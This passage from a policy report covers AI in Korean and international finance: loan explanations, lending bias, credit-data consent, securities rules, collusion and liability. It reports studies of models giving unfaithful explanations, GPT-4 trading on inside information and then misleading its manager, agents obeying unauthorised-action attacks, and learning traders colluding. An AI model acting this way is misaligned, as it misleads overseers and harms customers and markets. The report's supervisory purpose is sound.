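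The act may also leave a gap for tools that only employees see. It exempts users of AI, and its notice duty doesn't cover AI that a provider uses only for internal business. A bank that buys a screening tool for its loan officers could try to rely on either provision, even though the tool affects loan applicants. The FSC and the ministry could settle this with a joint statement.

Insurance customers face similar risks when an insurer uses AI to accept applicants or pay claims. *AI 금융의 새로운 과제, 소비자보호형 내부통제 구축해야* (2026), a column by 최미수, argues that financial firms' internal controls, which used to focus on staff misconduct, must now also cover data, algorithms and automated decisions. Loan screening and recruitment are only examples of high-impact decisions, so rejecting an insurance applicant with AI could also count as one.

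### The right to ask why

Since 5 August 2020, Korean customers have been able to demand an explanation of their credit evaluation and object to it, according to Asia Economy's *'Personal Credit Evaluation Response' Available on Credit Rating Agencies' Apps and Websites*. Shin & Kim's *Data privacy laws in Korea's fintech landscape* reports that the right also covers automated insurance calculations.

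At the card company BC Card, for example, a customer can use a request form to ask whether her evaluation was automated, what the result was, what the main criteria were and what kinds of data went into it. She can then correct mistakes, add information in her favour and ask for a new evaluation. BC Card's form for a new evaluation gives a record of paying health insurance on time as an example of helpful information. If the mistake came from another financial firm, she has to ask that firm to correct it. BC Card can refuse her request if, among other reasons, the correction is untrue or she has made repeated requests about the same transaction.

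This right, in Article 36-2 of the Credit Information Act, has two weaknesses. First, it covers only evaluations made without employees' involvement, as Baker McKenzie's *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making* explains. A similar right in the general privacy law is limited to "completely automated" systems, according to the text in Prighter's *Rights of Data Subjects for Automated Decision*. A bank could therefore have an employee click "approve" on each of the model's refusals and argue that neither right applies. A proposal that Edaily reported in October 2026 would close this gap for mortgages by setting limits based on how much the AI actually influences the decision, even if a person gives final approval.

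The other weakness is that customers have to know they can ask. In 2022, National Assembly researchers found that the vast majority of people had never used their rights over credit evaluations, according to Asia Economy's *Don't Request Credit Score Correction When Taking a Loan*. The FSS responded the following year by having banks mention the right in their loan documents, as Bu reports in *Exercise Your Right to Respond to Personal Credit Evaluation*. This was an easy improvement, but applicants often skim such documents and rarely reread them after a refusal.

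Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If the lender refuses credit, it must either give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them within 60 days. Saying that she failed to reach the required score isn't enough. If the refusal was based even partly on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to name the agency that supplied the report and disclose any credit score it used.

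The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) said in a 2022 circular that a lender can't use the complexity of its algorithm as an excuse for giving vague reasons for denying credit. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, but lenders must still give reasons because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B require them.

### One refused loan

Suppose a woman applies for a loan of 20 million won. The bank requires at least 600 points on its credit-scoring formula, and a typical successful applicant gets 656. Compared with that applicant, she loses 38 points because she has used 92% of her credit card limit, 21 because she started her job eight months ago, and 9 because she recently applied to three other lenders. Her score is 588, so the bank refuses the loan.

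An American bank would have to tell her these reasons, or tell her how to get them. In Korea she would have to ask. If the decision was fully automated, she could get the result, the main criteria and an outline of the data used. She could then correct a wrong employment date, for example, and request a new score.

Suppose she asks the chatbot instead, and the bank has given it her application and the decision to refuse it, but not her points. Because her salary is modest, the chatbot replies that her income was too low. She lost no points for income, so the answer is plausible but wrong. She might wait a year for a pay rise when paying off part of her card balance could have gained her the missing 12 points within weeks. The bank should have the scoring system supply the reasons and use the chatbot only to put them into plain language.

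Even the correct reasons depend on whom the bank compares the applicant with. If it compared her with the average applicant instead of the typical successful one, her short time in the job might lose her fewer points and rank lower among the reasons. With a simple formula, the bank can choose one comparison and apply it consistently. A complex model needs a separate method to estimate how much each factor mattered, and different methods can rank the factors differently.

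The problem is worse if a language model makes the decision and then explains it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice problems in which the correct answer to every worked example was "A". This made the models more likely to answer "A", but only one of the 426 explanations the researchers reviewed for such answers mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Anthropic researchers ran a similar test on newer models that write out their reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so about 39% of the time. Developers have since released much more capable models, but a fluent explanation is still weak evidence of what caused a decision.

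A bank can test a model's explanation by changing the supposed cause. If the explanation for refusing the woman is her income, the bank should rerun her application with a higher income and everything else the same. If the result is still a refusal every time, the explanation is probably wrong or incomplete. 임 reports in *"AI 과잉규제, 금융 혁신 위축…자율 거버넌스 유도해야"* (2026) that Seo Jeong-ho of the Korea Institute of Finance generally warns against over-regulating AI but still wants the authorities to spell out minimum requirements for explainability. This kind of test would be a good one to include in those requirements.

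### Evidence of lending bias

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024) reports the best-known experiment on lending bias in language models. Bowen, Price and colleagues took 1,000 real American mortgage applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, changing only the applicant's race and credit score. They then asked several companies' models whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate.

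GPT-4 Turbo, the main model, was 8.5% more likely to approve white applicants than otherwise identical Black applicants. At a credit score of 640, the model approved about 95% of white applicants but fewer than 80% of Black applicants. Black applicants needed a score about 120 points higher to be approved as often. When the researchers told the model to make unbiased decisions, the approval gap disappeared and the gap in interest rates narrowed.

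Since only race and credit score varied, the experiment is strong evidence that race itself affected the answers. But the researchers stated each applicant's race, which a bank wouldn't normally do, and the models had no lending policy to follow. The results therefore can't show how biased a bank's finished system would be.

A later hiring experiment, *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025), found that instructions against bias often stopped working when the test included realistic details, such as a description of the employer. The bias also ran the other way, favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men, with differences in interview rates of up to 12%. A bank therefore can't assume it knows which group its model will disadvantage, or that one sentence in the instructions will fix the problem.

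Removing sex or race from the application doesn't prevent discrimination, because other details can stand in for them. A gap in employment, for example, is more common among women who have raised children. The bank therefore has to compare results for real groups of applicants as well as test artificial pairs. Small gaps take a lot of data to find. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between approval rates of 95% and 93% at the usual 5% significance level, a bank would need about 2,200 applications from each group.

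Korea's Financial Consumer Protection Act bans unfair discrimination in contract terms on grounds such as sex, education or disability. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in credit on grounds including race, sex and age. In November 2025 the CFPB proposed to stop treating a neutral policy as discrimination under Regulation B merely because it harms one group more than another. The change would matter a lot for AI, which often produces unequal results that nobody intended.

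### Reforming consent for credit data

A chatbot needs customer data to give useful answers, and Korean rules on credit data have changed little since 1995, according to the Financial Services Commission's *Vice Chairman holds meeting on seeking improvements to personal credit data consent* (2026). A firm generally needs separate consent before it collects, uses, shares or looks up credit information, and it must ask again if the details change. 박 reports in *AI 막는 신용정보 동의제도 손본다* (2026) that these rules also apply to chatbots that analyse a customer's assets and agents that refinance loans. Each new type of data or new supplier can require fresh consent.

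The FSC set up an advisory panel in June 2026 to reform the consent system for personal credit information. The panel's experts said that the system relied too much on consent and produced long, complicated forms (MLex, *South Korea seeks to reform consent framework for personal credit information*, 2026). The criticism is fair, since a customer who has to accept twelve forms before using a chatbot has probably read none of them. A financial industry official told Financial News that consent given only as a formality lets firms avoid responsibility while customers are harmed (*We Will Ease Regulations on AI Adoption*, 2026).

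The FSC's plan of 25 August would let customers consent once in advance to an AI agent acting for them, provided the purpose and period are clear. Vague blanket consent would stay illegal. *AI가 대신 금리인하 요구하고 대환대출까지* (도, 2026) reports that the agents could request lower interest rates, refinance loans and claim forgotten insurance payouts. An earlier sandbox service that requested lower rates saved about 160,000 people a total of 100.3 billion won, or roughly 630,000 won each, a benefit that strict consent rules could block.

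The plan would also let companies in the same financial group share credit data for marketing, though the benefit to customers is less obvious. A bank's insurance affiliate could approach a borrower based on her spending. The FSC still has to seek changes to the Credit Information Act to allow this, as its summary of the August meeting confirms, although Money Today's *11 Years After Lock Is Lifted on Affiliate Information Sharing* (2026) presents the ban as already lifted. Bank officials told Money Today that combined data could help people with short credit histories get loans. That may be true, but the law could allow sharing for credit assessment without allowing it for marketing.

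In November 2026 the interior ministry and the privacy regulator invited about 200 citizens to discuss AI and personal data. One option is to replace prior consent with notice and a right to refuse (김, 2026, *AI 시대 개인정보 '사전 동의→고지 후 거부' 전환 논의…국민 200명 토론*). This would be easier for everyone, but people who ignore the notice would share their data by default. It would make more sense for fraud checks than for marketing.

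Weaker consent rules also make penalties more important. On 9 September the FSC fined Tongyang Life about 7 billion won for giving customers' credit information to its own sales agency without consent, though the FSS's sanctions committee had calculated a fine of about 140 billion won (Financial News, 2026). A week later the FSC began revising the formula, which starts from a firm's total revenue and has only three levels of seriousness. The new formula will reflect the type of data, the number of people and the harm, according to *금융사 개인정보 유출 과징금 손질* (도, 2026). More levels would be fairer, but if fines end up much lower, some firms may decide it is worth ignoring a customer's refusal.

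### Good outcomes and access to people

The United Kingdom's Consumer Duty covers most of these harms with one broad standard. Since July 2023, it has required financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. They must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm and help customers pursue their financial goals. The FCA groups the outcomes under products, price, understanding and support.

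If the loan chatbot misquoted fees, a British bank couldn't defend itself just by producing a document with the correct ones. The FCA would ask whether the bank had tested if customers understood the answers, monitored the results and acted on what it found. The Duty also covers support after the sale. If a customer can take out a loan through the chatbot in five minutes but has to wait 50 minutes on the phone to dispute a fee, the bank is probably in breach. Because the standard is so broad, a bank can't always tell in advance whether it has done enough to comply.

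The Consumer Duty doesn't give refused borrowers a general right to detailed reasons. Under older consumer credit law, a lender that refuses a borrower because of information from a credit agency must tell them so and name the agency, so that they can check their file.

The HKMA's August 2024 circular is more specific about generative AI. It builds on 2019 principles on governance, fairness, transparency and data privacy. Under the circular, banks should tell customers when they use generative AI and explain its limits. In the early stages, a person should keep control of decisions so that the AI's output is accurate and not misleading. Banks should also let customers opt out and ask for a person where possible, and otherwise give them a way to have the AI's decision reviewed.

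### Do disclosure, opt-outs and human review work?

Telling customers that they are talking to a chatbot affects what they buy. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) studied sales calls offering loan renewals to about 6,200 customers of an Asian financial company. Chatbots that didn't identify themselves sold as well as experienced staff. When the chatbot said at the start that it was a machine, sales fell by almost 80%. Customers clearly cared whether they were talking to a machine, which is a good reason to require disclosure, but the drop in sales gives firms a reason to make the notice easy to miss. Disclosure also doesn't help customers tell whether the chatbot has quoted the right fee.

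Letting customers opt out of a chatbot helps only if the human service is good. A customer who asks for a person and joins an hour-long queue will often go back to the chatbot. The CFPB warned in 2023 that bank chatbots could trap customers in "doom loops" of useless replies. Supervisors should therefore check that an opt-out exists and measure how long customers take to reach someone who can solve their problem.

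Human reviewers tend to accept what a machine proposes, so human review may protect customers less than it appears to. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assess 50 breast scans with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were better at resisting bad advice, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 45%.

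The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025) found similar evidence in lending when it tested about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy on hiring and loan decisions. They were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one designed to be fair. A bank can't rely on a loan officer to notice bias that shows up only across hundreds of cases.

Review works better if the loan officer makes a provisional decision before seeing the model's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the design made them think first than when it only showed them explanations. Participants liked these think-first designs less, and bank staff may feel the same. The extra work can be manageable if the bank limits it to refusals. At ten minutes each, 300 refusals a day would take 50 hours of staff time a day, or about six full-time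 reviewers. Supervisors could then ask how often those reviewers overturn the model's decisions, and why.

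## Applying securities rules to AI advice, trading and disclosure

If the bank's securities affiliate adapts the loan chatbot to answer questions about shares and funds, wrong answers become more expensive and harder to put right. The bank can refund a repayment fee that the chatbot misquoted. But if the chatbot steers a customer into a volatile fund a year before she needs the money, she may lose a third of her savings, and nobody can say exactly how much of that loss the chatbot caused.

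Some securities duties resemble those for loans, such as the duty to give advice that suits the customer's goals, finances and tolerance for losses. Others go further by requiring firms to supervise and record what they tell investors, so that an examiner can check it years later. Supervisors also watch trading, because a large order moves the price even for people who have never dealt with the firm. Because people invest based on what firms tell them, a false claim about using AI can break the law even if no AI gives a wrong answer.

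### Hong Kong's circular on language models

The Securities and Futures Commission (SFC), which licenses Hong Kong's brokers, advisers and fund managers, issued a circular on generative AI language models on 12 November 2024. It took effect immediately, according to Clifford Chance's *SFC's Circular to licensed corporations* (2024), and firms were already using the models to answer clients' questions and write research reports. The circular also covers products built on another company's model, as A&O Shearman's *Hong Kong SFC issues circular on the use of generative AI* explains.

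The circular requires senior managers to stay involved for as long as the firm uses a model and to put qualified people in charge of developing or buying it. Freshfields notes that firms must validate any model they build or customise before using it. Firms must also protect the model and client data from attack, choose suppliers carefully and monitor them. IQ-EQ's *Use of generative AI language models by financial institutions* lists dependence on a few suppliers among the risks. A contingency plan for losing a supplier is of little use unless the firm has already tested its chatbot on a second model.

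The SFC treats investment advice and research as high-risk uses that need extra measures, according to Ocorian's *Generative AI* (2025). A person should check that the output is factually accurate before it reaches the client. The firm should also test whether rewording a question changes the answer, and tell clients prominently that they are dealing with AI and that it can be wrong.

The human check largely rules out instant advice and, as with loan questions, takes too much staff time to apply to every conversation. The affiliate could let the chatbot answer factual questions on its own, such as "What does this fund invest in?", and send requests for advice, such as "Should I move my savings into it?", to an adviser. But clients ask both in the same conversation, so the firm has to test how often its software treats a request for advice as a factual question.

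The SFC does not appear to have revised the circular. Digital Policy Alert's *SFC circular to licensed corporations on the use of generative AI models* still listed only the original version in June 2026, three months after the SFC joined Hong Kong's AI sandbox.

### Conflicts of interest and the withdrawn American proposal

An AI adviser can give accurate information and still favor the firm over the customer. Suppose a chatbot can suggest two similar funds, one that charges 0.5% a year and the firm's own, which charges 1.5%. If the firm tunes the chatbot to raise revenue, the chatbot will suggest the firm's fund more often. A customer who invests $10,000 in that fund pays about $100 a year more than she would in the other.

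In July 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed requiring brokers and investment advisers to look for conflicts of interest in the predictive technology they use with investors. They would have had to eliminate any conflict that put the firm's interests first, or neutralise its effect. Disclosing the conflict would not have been enough. Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025) describes the aim as stopping firms from using technology to influence investors to their detriment and the firm's benefit.

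Firms objected that the proposal defined technology so broadly that the definition could cover a spreadsheet used to forecast returns. The criticism was fair, because a firm might have withdrawn a harmless calculator rather than document its conflicts. On 12 June 2025 the SEC withdrew the proposal along with 13 others. In its notice, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), the agency ruled out issuing final rules based on these proposals. Proskauer's *SEC withdraws fourteen rule proposals* points out that any new attempt has to begin with a new proposal and public comment.

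Existing law still covers the two funds. An American broker must act in a retail customer's best interest when recommending an investment, and an investment adviser owes its clients a broader duty of loyalty. Fee conflicts are also among the SEC's examination priorities for 2027 (Almazora, 2026, *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus*).

The withdrawal of the 2023 proposal matters more for software that influences customers without recommending anything. A broker's app could detect that a customer trades whenever she gets an alert about a jump in a share price, and send her more of these alerts. The broker would earn more from her trading, but its best-interest duty may not apply because it never recommended a trade. The proposal would have covered those alerts.

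### Penalties for false claims about AI

Securities law already bans misleading statements to investors, so the SEC needed no new rule to act against firms that exaggerate their use of AI, a practice known as AI washing. The table lists four such cases that the SEC settled.

| Case | Claim | What the SEC found | Civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, March 2024 | Its AI used clients' data to choose investments | It had no such system | $225,000 |
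| Global Predictions, March 2024 | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | The claim was false | $175,000 |
| Rimar Capital, October 2024 | It used AI to trade for clients | It had greatly overstated its technology | $310,000 in total |
| Presto Automation, January 2025 | Its voice system removed the need for staff to take drive-through orders | Most orders needed human help | None |

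Delphia had admitted to SEC examiners in 2021 that it had not built the system, but it kept advertising it. The penalties are small compared with those the SEC imposed for poor record keeping, which totaled more than $600 million across over 70 firms in the year to September 2024. The missing records were mainly business messages that staff sent through unapproved apps. Criminal charges are a stronger deterrent. In April 2025, federal prosecutors and the SEC charged the founder of the shopping app Nate, who had raised more than $42 million. They allege that workers manually completed the purchases he said were made by AI.

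These were relatively easy cases because the technology did not exist or did not work as described. A firm that has a real AI system but exaggerates how good it is would be harder to judge. If the affiliate were an American adviser and advertised that its chatbot "finds the right fund for you", it would need a reasonable basis for believing it could prove this to the SEC. A few satisfied customers would not be enough. The firm would need test results comparing the chatbot's suggestions with those of qualified advisers for the same customers.

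### What FINRA expects of brokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes rules for American brokers and examines them under the SEC's oversight. *GenAI*, part of FINRA's 2026 oversight report, reminds firms that its rules are meant to apply whatever technology a firm uses. Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a supervisory system suited to its business. If a firm uses AI in that system, for example to search staff emails for misconduct, its procedures may need to address how reliable and accurate the model is.

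FINRA's communications rules are hard to apply to a chatbot. A qualified supervisor must generally approve a message in advance if the firm sends it to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. A message to 25 or fewer counts as correspondence, which the firm can review afterwards. A chatbot writes each reply for one customer, which looks like correspondence. But if 500 customers ask about the same fund in a week and receive nearly the same paragraph, the firm has in effect sent one message to all of them. A firm could avoid this problem by having a supervisor approve standard explanations of its main products for the chatbot to quote.

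FINRA suggests that firms store prompts and outputs, record which version of a model they used and when, and have people check regularly for errors and bias. A firm that keeps no log can't reliably recreate a conversation by rerunning the prompt. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment in which researchers reran AI agents on identical financial tasks more than 4,700 times. The most advanced models tested repeated themselves in 50 to 96% of cases.

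As with refused loans, an examiner can't rely on the AI's own account of its reasons. Ren and colleagues also review an experiment in which GPT-4, acting as a trader, usually traded on illegal inside information and then tended to give its manager a different explanation for the trade. GPT-4 is an old model, but a firm should still record what information an agent received.

FINRA published its 2027 oversight report on 7 December 2026. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reports that 25% of member firms had told FINRA they used generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. This is far below the 71% in the Cambridge survey, probably in part because many FINRA members are small. For AI agents, FINRA suggests narrow access to the firm's systems, detailed activity logs and clear authority to shut an agent down. It also suggests keeping agents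 out of systems that trade, make payments or change accounts.

That last suggestion conflicts with what some firms want to build. In January 2026, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer listed agents that devise trading strategies and execute the trades among the kinds firms were exploring (Ruppert, in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*). Neither the list nor the suggested safeguards create new rules, so a firm may give an agent access to trading if it can supervise the agent properly.

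One way to prevent unauthorised trades is to let an AI agent propose trades but not place them. Ren and colleagues describe a test in which an agent with direct access accepted all 36 attempts to make it carry out an unauthorised action. An agent with the rules written into its instructions accepted 20. When separate software checked each proposal against the customer's mandate and the required approvals, it blocked all 36 attempts and allowed all eight legitimate requests. The test was small and the researchers chose the attacks, but the design is sound because persuading the model is no longer enough to get an order placed.

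### Korea's test for robo-advisers

Korea already tests robo-advisers, which are programs that ask about an investor's finances and attitude to risk, then recommend or manage a portfolio. A robo-adviser must pass the test before it can advise investors or manage their money without a human professional. Koscom, a technology company majority-owned by the Korean stock exchange, has run the test since 2016.

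The program has to assess the investor's profile, spread her money across different investments, and check at least once a quarter whether the portfolio still suits her. The firm also needs protection against hacking and a specialist to maintain the system. In the original test, each algorithm managed real money for about six months in portfolios with different levels of risk, and a committee of outside experts then reviewed the results.

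A six-month test can show whether a program follows its own rules, but it is far too short to show whether the program invests well. If a portfolio's returns typically vary by 10 percentage points a year, they vary by about seven over six months. An algorithm that added two points a year would gain only one in that time, and luck could easily hide a gain that small. Customers who take a pass as a sign of good returns are therefore mistaken.

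Koscom's test suits a conventional robo-adviser better than a chatbot. A robo-adviser normally produces the same portfolio from the same investor answers, whereas a chatbot's developer could replace the model before a six-month test ended. The affiliate could use a tested algorithm to choose the portfolio and the chatbot only to explain the choice. The test would then cover the choice of portfolio, and the firm could retest the explanations whenever the model changed.

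The securities services in Korea's sandbox mostly leave the investment decision to someone else. KB Securities and NH Investment & Securities were among the nine firms in the first group of generative AI designations, which included services that answer financial questions and discuss asset management. In Mirae Asset's recorded-video service, every customer hears the same approved explanation of a product, and the chatbot answers only follow-up questions. The chatbot could still undo the video's warning if, for example, a customer asks "Could I lose all of it?" and it gives a reassuring wrong answer.

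### Will firms that use the same model trade alike?

Testing each firm's AI separately can't show what happens when many firms use similar systems. In February 2025 Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, warned that generative AI could lead to herding and amplify market swings (Treasury & Risk, *AI's speed presents risks to financial markets*, 2025).

Suppose 50 firms use AI to read company results, and each system misreads one report in ten. If the errors are independent, about five firms will misread a given report and sell the company's shares by mistake, and the other 45 can buy from them. If all 50 use the same model and it makes the same error for each, they all sell at once. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) argues more generally that markets can cope with naive traders whose errors are independent, but may not cope with traders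 who all make the same errors.

Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025) found some reassuring evidence in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, which repeated classic laboratory studies of herding using language models in place of people. The models relied mostly on their private information and followed the crowd less than humans did, although the researchers could induce them to herd by changing the setup. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), prices in simulated markets of AI traders also stayed close to what the asset was worth, with fewer booms and busts than in human markets.

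In contrast to some other simulations, *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that AI traders expected recent price trends to continue, as human investors often do. The AI traders also tended to sell winning investments too early and keep losing ones too long, a habit called the disposition effect. Results seem to depend heavily on the model, the instructions and the market's design.

Even the reassuring results do not rule out shared errors. Fifty copies of a model can all make the same mistake even if none of them follows the others. The AI traders that priced assets sensibly also had more similar final portfolio values than human traders did, which is weak evidence that they behaved alike.

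### Can trading agents learn to coordinate?

Trading programs might also learn to avoid competing with each other. Suppose two programs have information showing that a share priced at $100 is really worth $110, and the price rises by $1 for every 100 shares they buy. For simplicity, assume they pay the final price for all their shares. If each buys 250, the price reaches $105 and each makes $1,250. Either one could make about $1,406 by buying 375 while the other still buys 250, but the other's profit would fall to about $938. If both compete, each buys about 333 and makes only about $1,111.

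Both programs therefore profit from holding back their trading, as long as neither starts trading more aggressively. Other investors lose because they sell to the programs at lower prices and the price stays further from the share's real value.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found that simple learning programs can reach this outcome in a simulated market without communicating. The programs used reinforcement learning, trying different trades and repeating the profitable ones. They learned to hold back in two ways. In markets with little random trading and relatively inefficient prices, they learned to trade aggressively after an unusual price move, which punished any program that had stopped holding back. In other markets, a program that lost money on a large trade at an unlucky moment stopped trying large trades, so it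 never discovered that they were usually profitable. The researchers call this second mechanism "artificial stupidity".

In *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the columnist Aaron Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion", arguing that people can't collude without an agreement and that the researchers found none. American antitrust law does require an agreement for collusion. But other investors lose the same amount whether or not the programs agreed, so supervisors may face a harmful practice that they can't easily punish.

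Dou and colleagues present their simulation as a proof of concept. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, measured how often such behaviour arises in a simpler simulation of firms selling ordinary products. Two identical firms with constant costs repeatedly set prices using learning programs that had access only to market prices and their own profits. The programs could learn to keep prices high within 50,000 rounds. In 36% of the simulations, they also learned to punish price cuts severely enough to make a one-round cut unprofitable.

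The 36% is not an estimate for share trading, because Frick's two firms faced entirely predictable demand, whereas a stock market has thousands of participants, constant news and traders who know different things. It is also unclear how long 50,000 rounds would take in practice. At one round a second they would take about 14 hours, but at one per trading day about 200 years. Neither experiment used language models, and the programs in Dou and colleagues' simulation all used the same algorithm with the same settings, which made coordination easier.

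Language models have coordinated in other simulations. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) found that AI sellers colluded much more when they could message each other and less under regulatory oversight, according to a survey by Ren and colleagues. But the survey found almost no research on agents trading together in live markets, so nobody knows how common coordination by trading agents is.

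### IOSCO's toolkit and what supervisors can measure

Some protections, such as circuit breakers, work regardless of what caused the problem. Circuit breakers halt trading after extreme price moves, and *Agentic Trading* (2026) notes that this gives people time to find out whether a sudden fall reflects real news. They would do little about two programs that earn excessive profits every day without moving prices sharply.

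To detect that, supervisors need to know which firms use which models. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), a global association of securities regulators, published a supervisory toolkit on 25 May 2026. The toolkit is not binding, and it covers all types of AI, including agents, at every stage of a system's life, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026). Investment Executive's *IOSCO takes on growing AI risk* reports that the toolkit also includes metrics for tracking how firms adopt and use AI.

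The metrics will be most useful if supervisors in different countries collect the same ones, since firms in Seoul, London and New York may use the same American model. But even complete data would show only that firms could trade alike. Supervisors would have to compare the data with order records to find out whether firms with the same model buy and sell together more often than other firms do. Standard measures of herding exist, but Ren and colleagues found no study that had applied them to AI agents in live trading.

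Order records usually identify the firm but not the model behind the trade. IOSCO is reviewing how firms govern, disclose and keep records of AI, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Publication of IOSCO AI Supervisory Toolkit and Industry Practices Review survey* (2026). IOSCO could use the review to recommend that firms record the model and version behind each AI-generated order. This would add little cost to new systems and let supervisors compare orders by model.

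## Deciding who is responsible when AI advises or acts

Good records let a supervisor find out which model produced a wrong answer or a bad trade, but the supervisor must still decide who should put it right and who, if anyone, should be penalized. Both decisions get harder when an AI agent can move customers' money as well as talk to them.

### Following one wrong answer up the chain

The customer whom the loan chatbot misinformed has repaid her loan, and the bank has charged her an early repayment fee of 800,000 won. Suppose investigators find out how the mistake arose. The bank rents the chatbot from a Korean software supplier, which built it on an American developer's model. In March the developer released a new version that sometimes skipped the exceptions at the end of a long clause, and the supplier switched to it without telling the bank. The bank had tested the chatbot only once,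 before launch, and the executive in charge of digital banking had never asked for more tests.

| Link | How it could have prevented the error | What it owes the customer | Can the financial supervisor reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Check the reply against her contract | Not applicable, though a court might reduce her compensation if she ignored a clear written explanation | Not applicable |
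| Bank | Retest after each update, or have ordinary software look up the fee | Her money back | Yes |
| Named executive | Insist on a retest before any change of model | Normally nothing personally | Yes, with a personal sanction |
| Software supplier | Warn the bank and keep the old version running | Usually nothing directly; it answers to the bank under their contract | Only in part |
| AI developer | Test the update better and give notice | Usually nothing directly; it answers to the supplier | Seldom |

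The bank was in the best position to prevent the error because it had the correct fee and controlled what the chatbot could say. Under Korea's Financial Consumer Protection Act, it must also compensate the customer for breaching its duty to explain the product, unless it proves that it acted neither intentionally nor negligently.

A company is unlikely to escape responsibility by blaming its software. Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, and the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay the passenger about C$800. The decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but the same reasoning fits a bank, whose customers can't know which company produced which part of a reply.

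The bank can then try to recover the money from its supplier. Suppose the same fault misled 3,000 borrowers and the bank refunded 2.4 billion won. Software contracts commonly cap the supplier's liability at about a year's fees. If the bank pays the supplier 300 million won a year, it would bear the other 2.1 billion under such a cap. The supplier probably has a similar contract with the developer, so the developer may lose almost nothing even though its update triggered the error. A developer with more to lose would probably test its updates harder and give longer notice, but it would also charge more and still couldn't check bank fees it hadn't seen.

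Product liability law doesn't fill this gap. The EU's revised directive treats software as a product if a company puts it on the market after 9 December 2026, but it covers injury, damaged property and lost data, not a purely financial loss from a misquoted fee.

### Naming an executive

When a bank is fined over a chatbot, its shareholders bear most of the cost, and the people who chose to launch the chatbot may have left by then. Korea and the UK therefore also hold individual executives responsible.

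Korea's version is the responsibility map, which it introduced in July 2024 by amending its law on the governance of financial companies. Each executive has a written statement of the areas they must control, and a diagram shows how the statements fit together, so that each area has exactly one owner. The board approves the map and the firm submits it to the authorities. Banks and financial holding companies had to submit their maps by January 2025 and large insurers and securities firms by July 2025, while the smallest firms have until July 2027. The chief executive must also oversee the whole system of controls. If an executive neglects these duties, the authorities can impose sanctions as severe as a demand for dismissal, but they can reduce or waive the sanctions if the executive took considerable care.

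The loan chatbot falls under several areas on such a map, including lending, consumer protection, technology and security. If four executives each assume that another is watching for model updates, no one will be watching for them. The bank could prevent this by adding a line to one executive's statement, such as "approves every change to the chatbot's model and can switch it off".

Korea's voluntary AI guidelines could shift responsibility to more junior staff, because the FSC gives ultimate responsibility for decisions to whoever supervises the AI. A bank might take this to mean the employee who reviews a sample of the chatbot's replies. That employee can't redesign the chatbot, delay an update or hire more reviewers, so blaming them would do little to prevent the next mistake. The executive should be held responsible first, because the map, unlike the guidelines, is legally binding.

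After the cyberattacks of autumn 2026, the FSC also began working on measures to hold chief executives and boards more accountable for security, but gave no details at the time. Its secretary general, Shin Jin-chang, complained that firms still failed to meet basic requirements despite repeated calls for inspections, as Park reports. Heavier penalties alone might not achieve much, since chief executives already had a duty to oversee controls when the attacks happened. Requiring boards to see regular lists of uninstalled security updates and of every connection to an outside AI model would help more, because directors who had seen the lists could not later claim ignorance.

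The UK's Senior Managers Regime, which Korea studied when it designed its map, has applied to banks since 2016. The regulators approve senior managers before they start, and each manager has a Statement of Responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulators can penalise the manager only if they prove that he or she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

### Can an executive answer for a model that nobody at the bank can inspect?

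Bank employees often object that they can't be responsible for an AI model they can't examine. The developer keeps its training data secret, and even its engineers can't fully explain why the model skipped an exception. These employees argue that naming a responsible executive only provides someone to blame.

A British case from before generative AI suggests that a senior manager can be held responsible for failing to oversee a technology supplier. In 2018 TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform that a supplier had built, and many customers could not use their accounts properly for weeks. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not making sure that the bank supervised the supplier properly and got enough assurance that the supplier was ready. He did not have to find the faults in the supplier's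 code himself.

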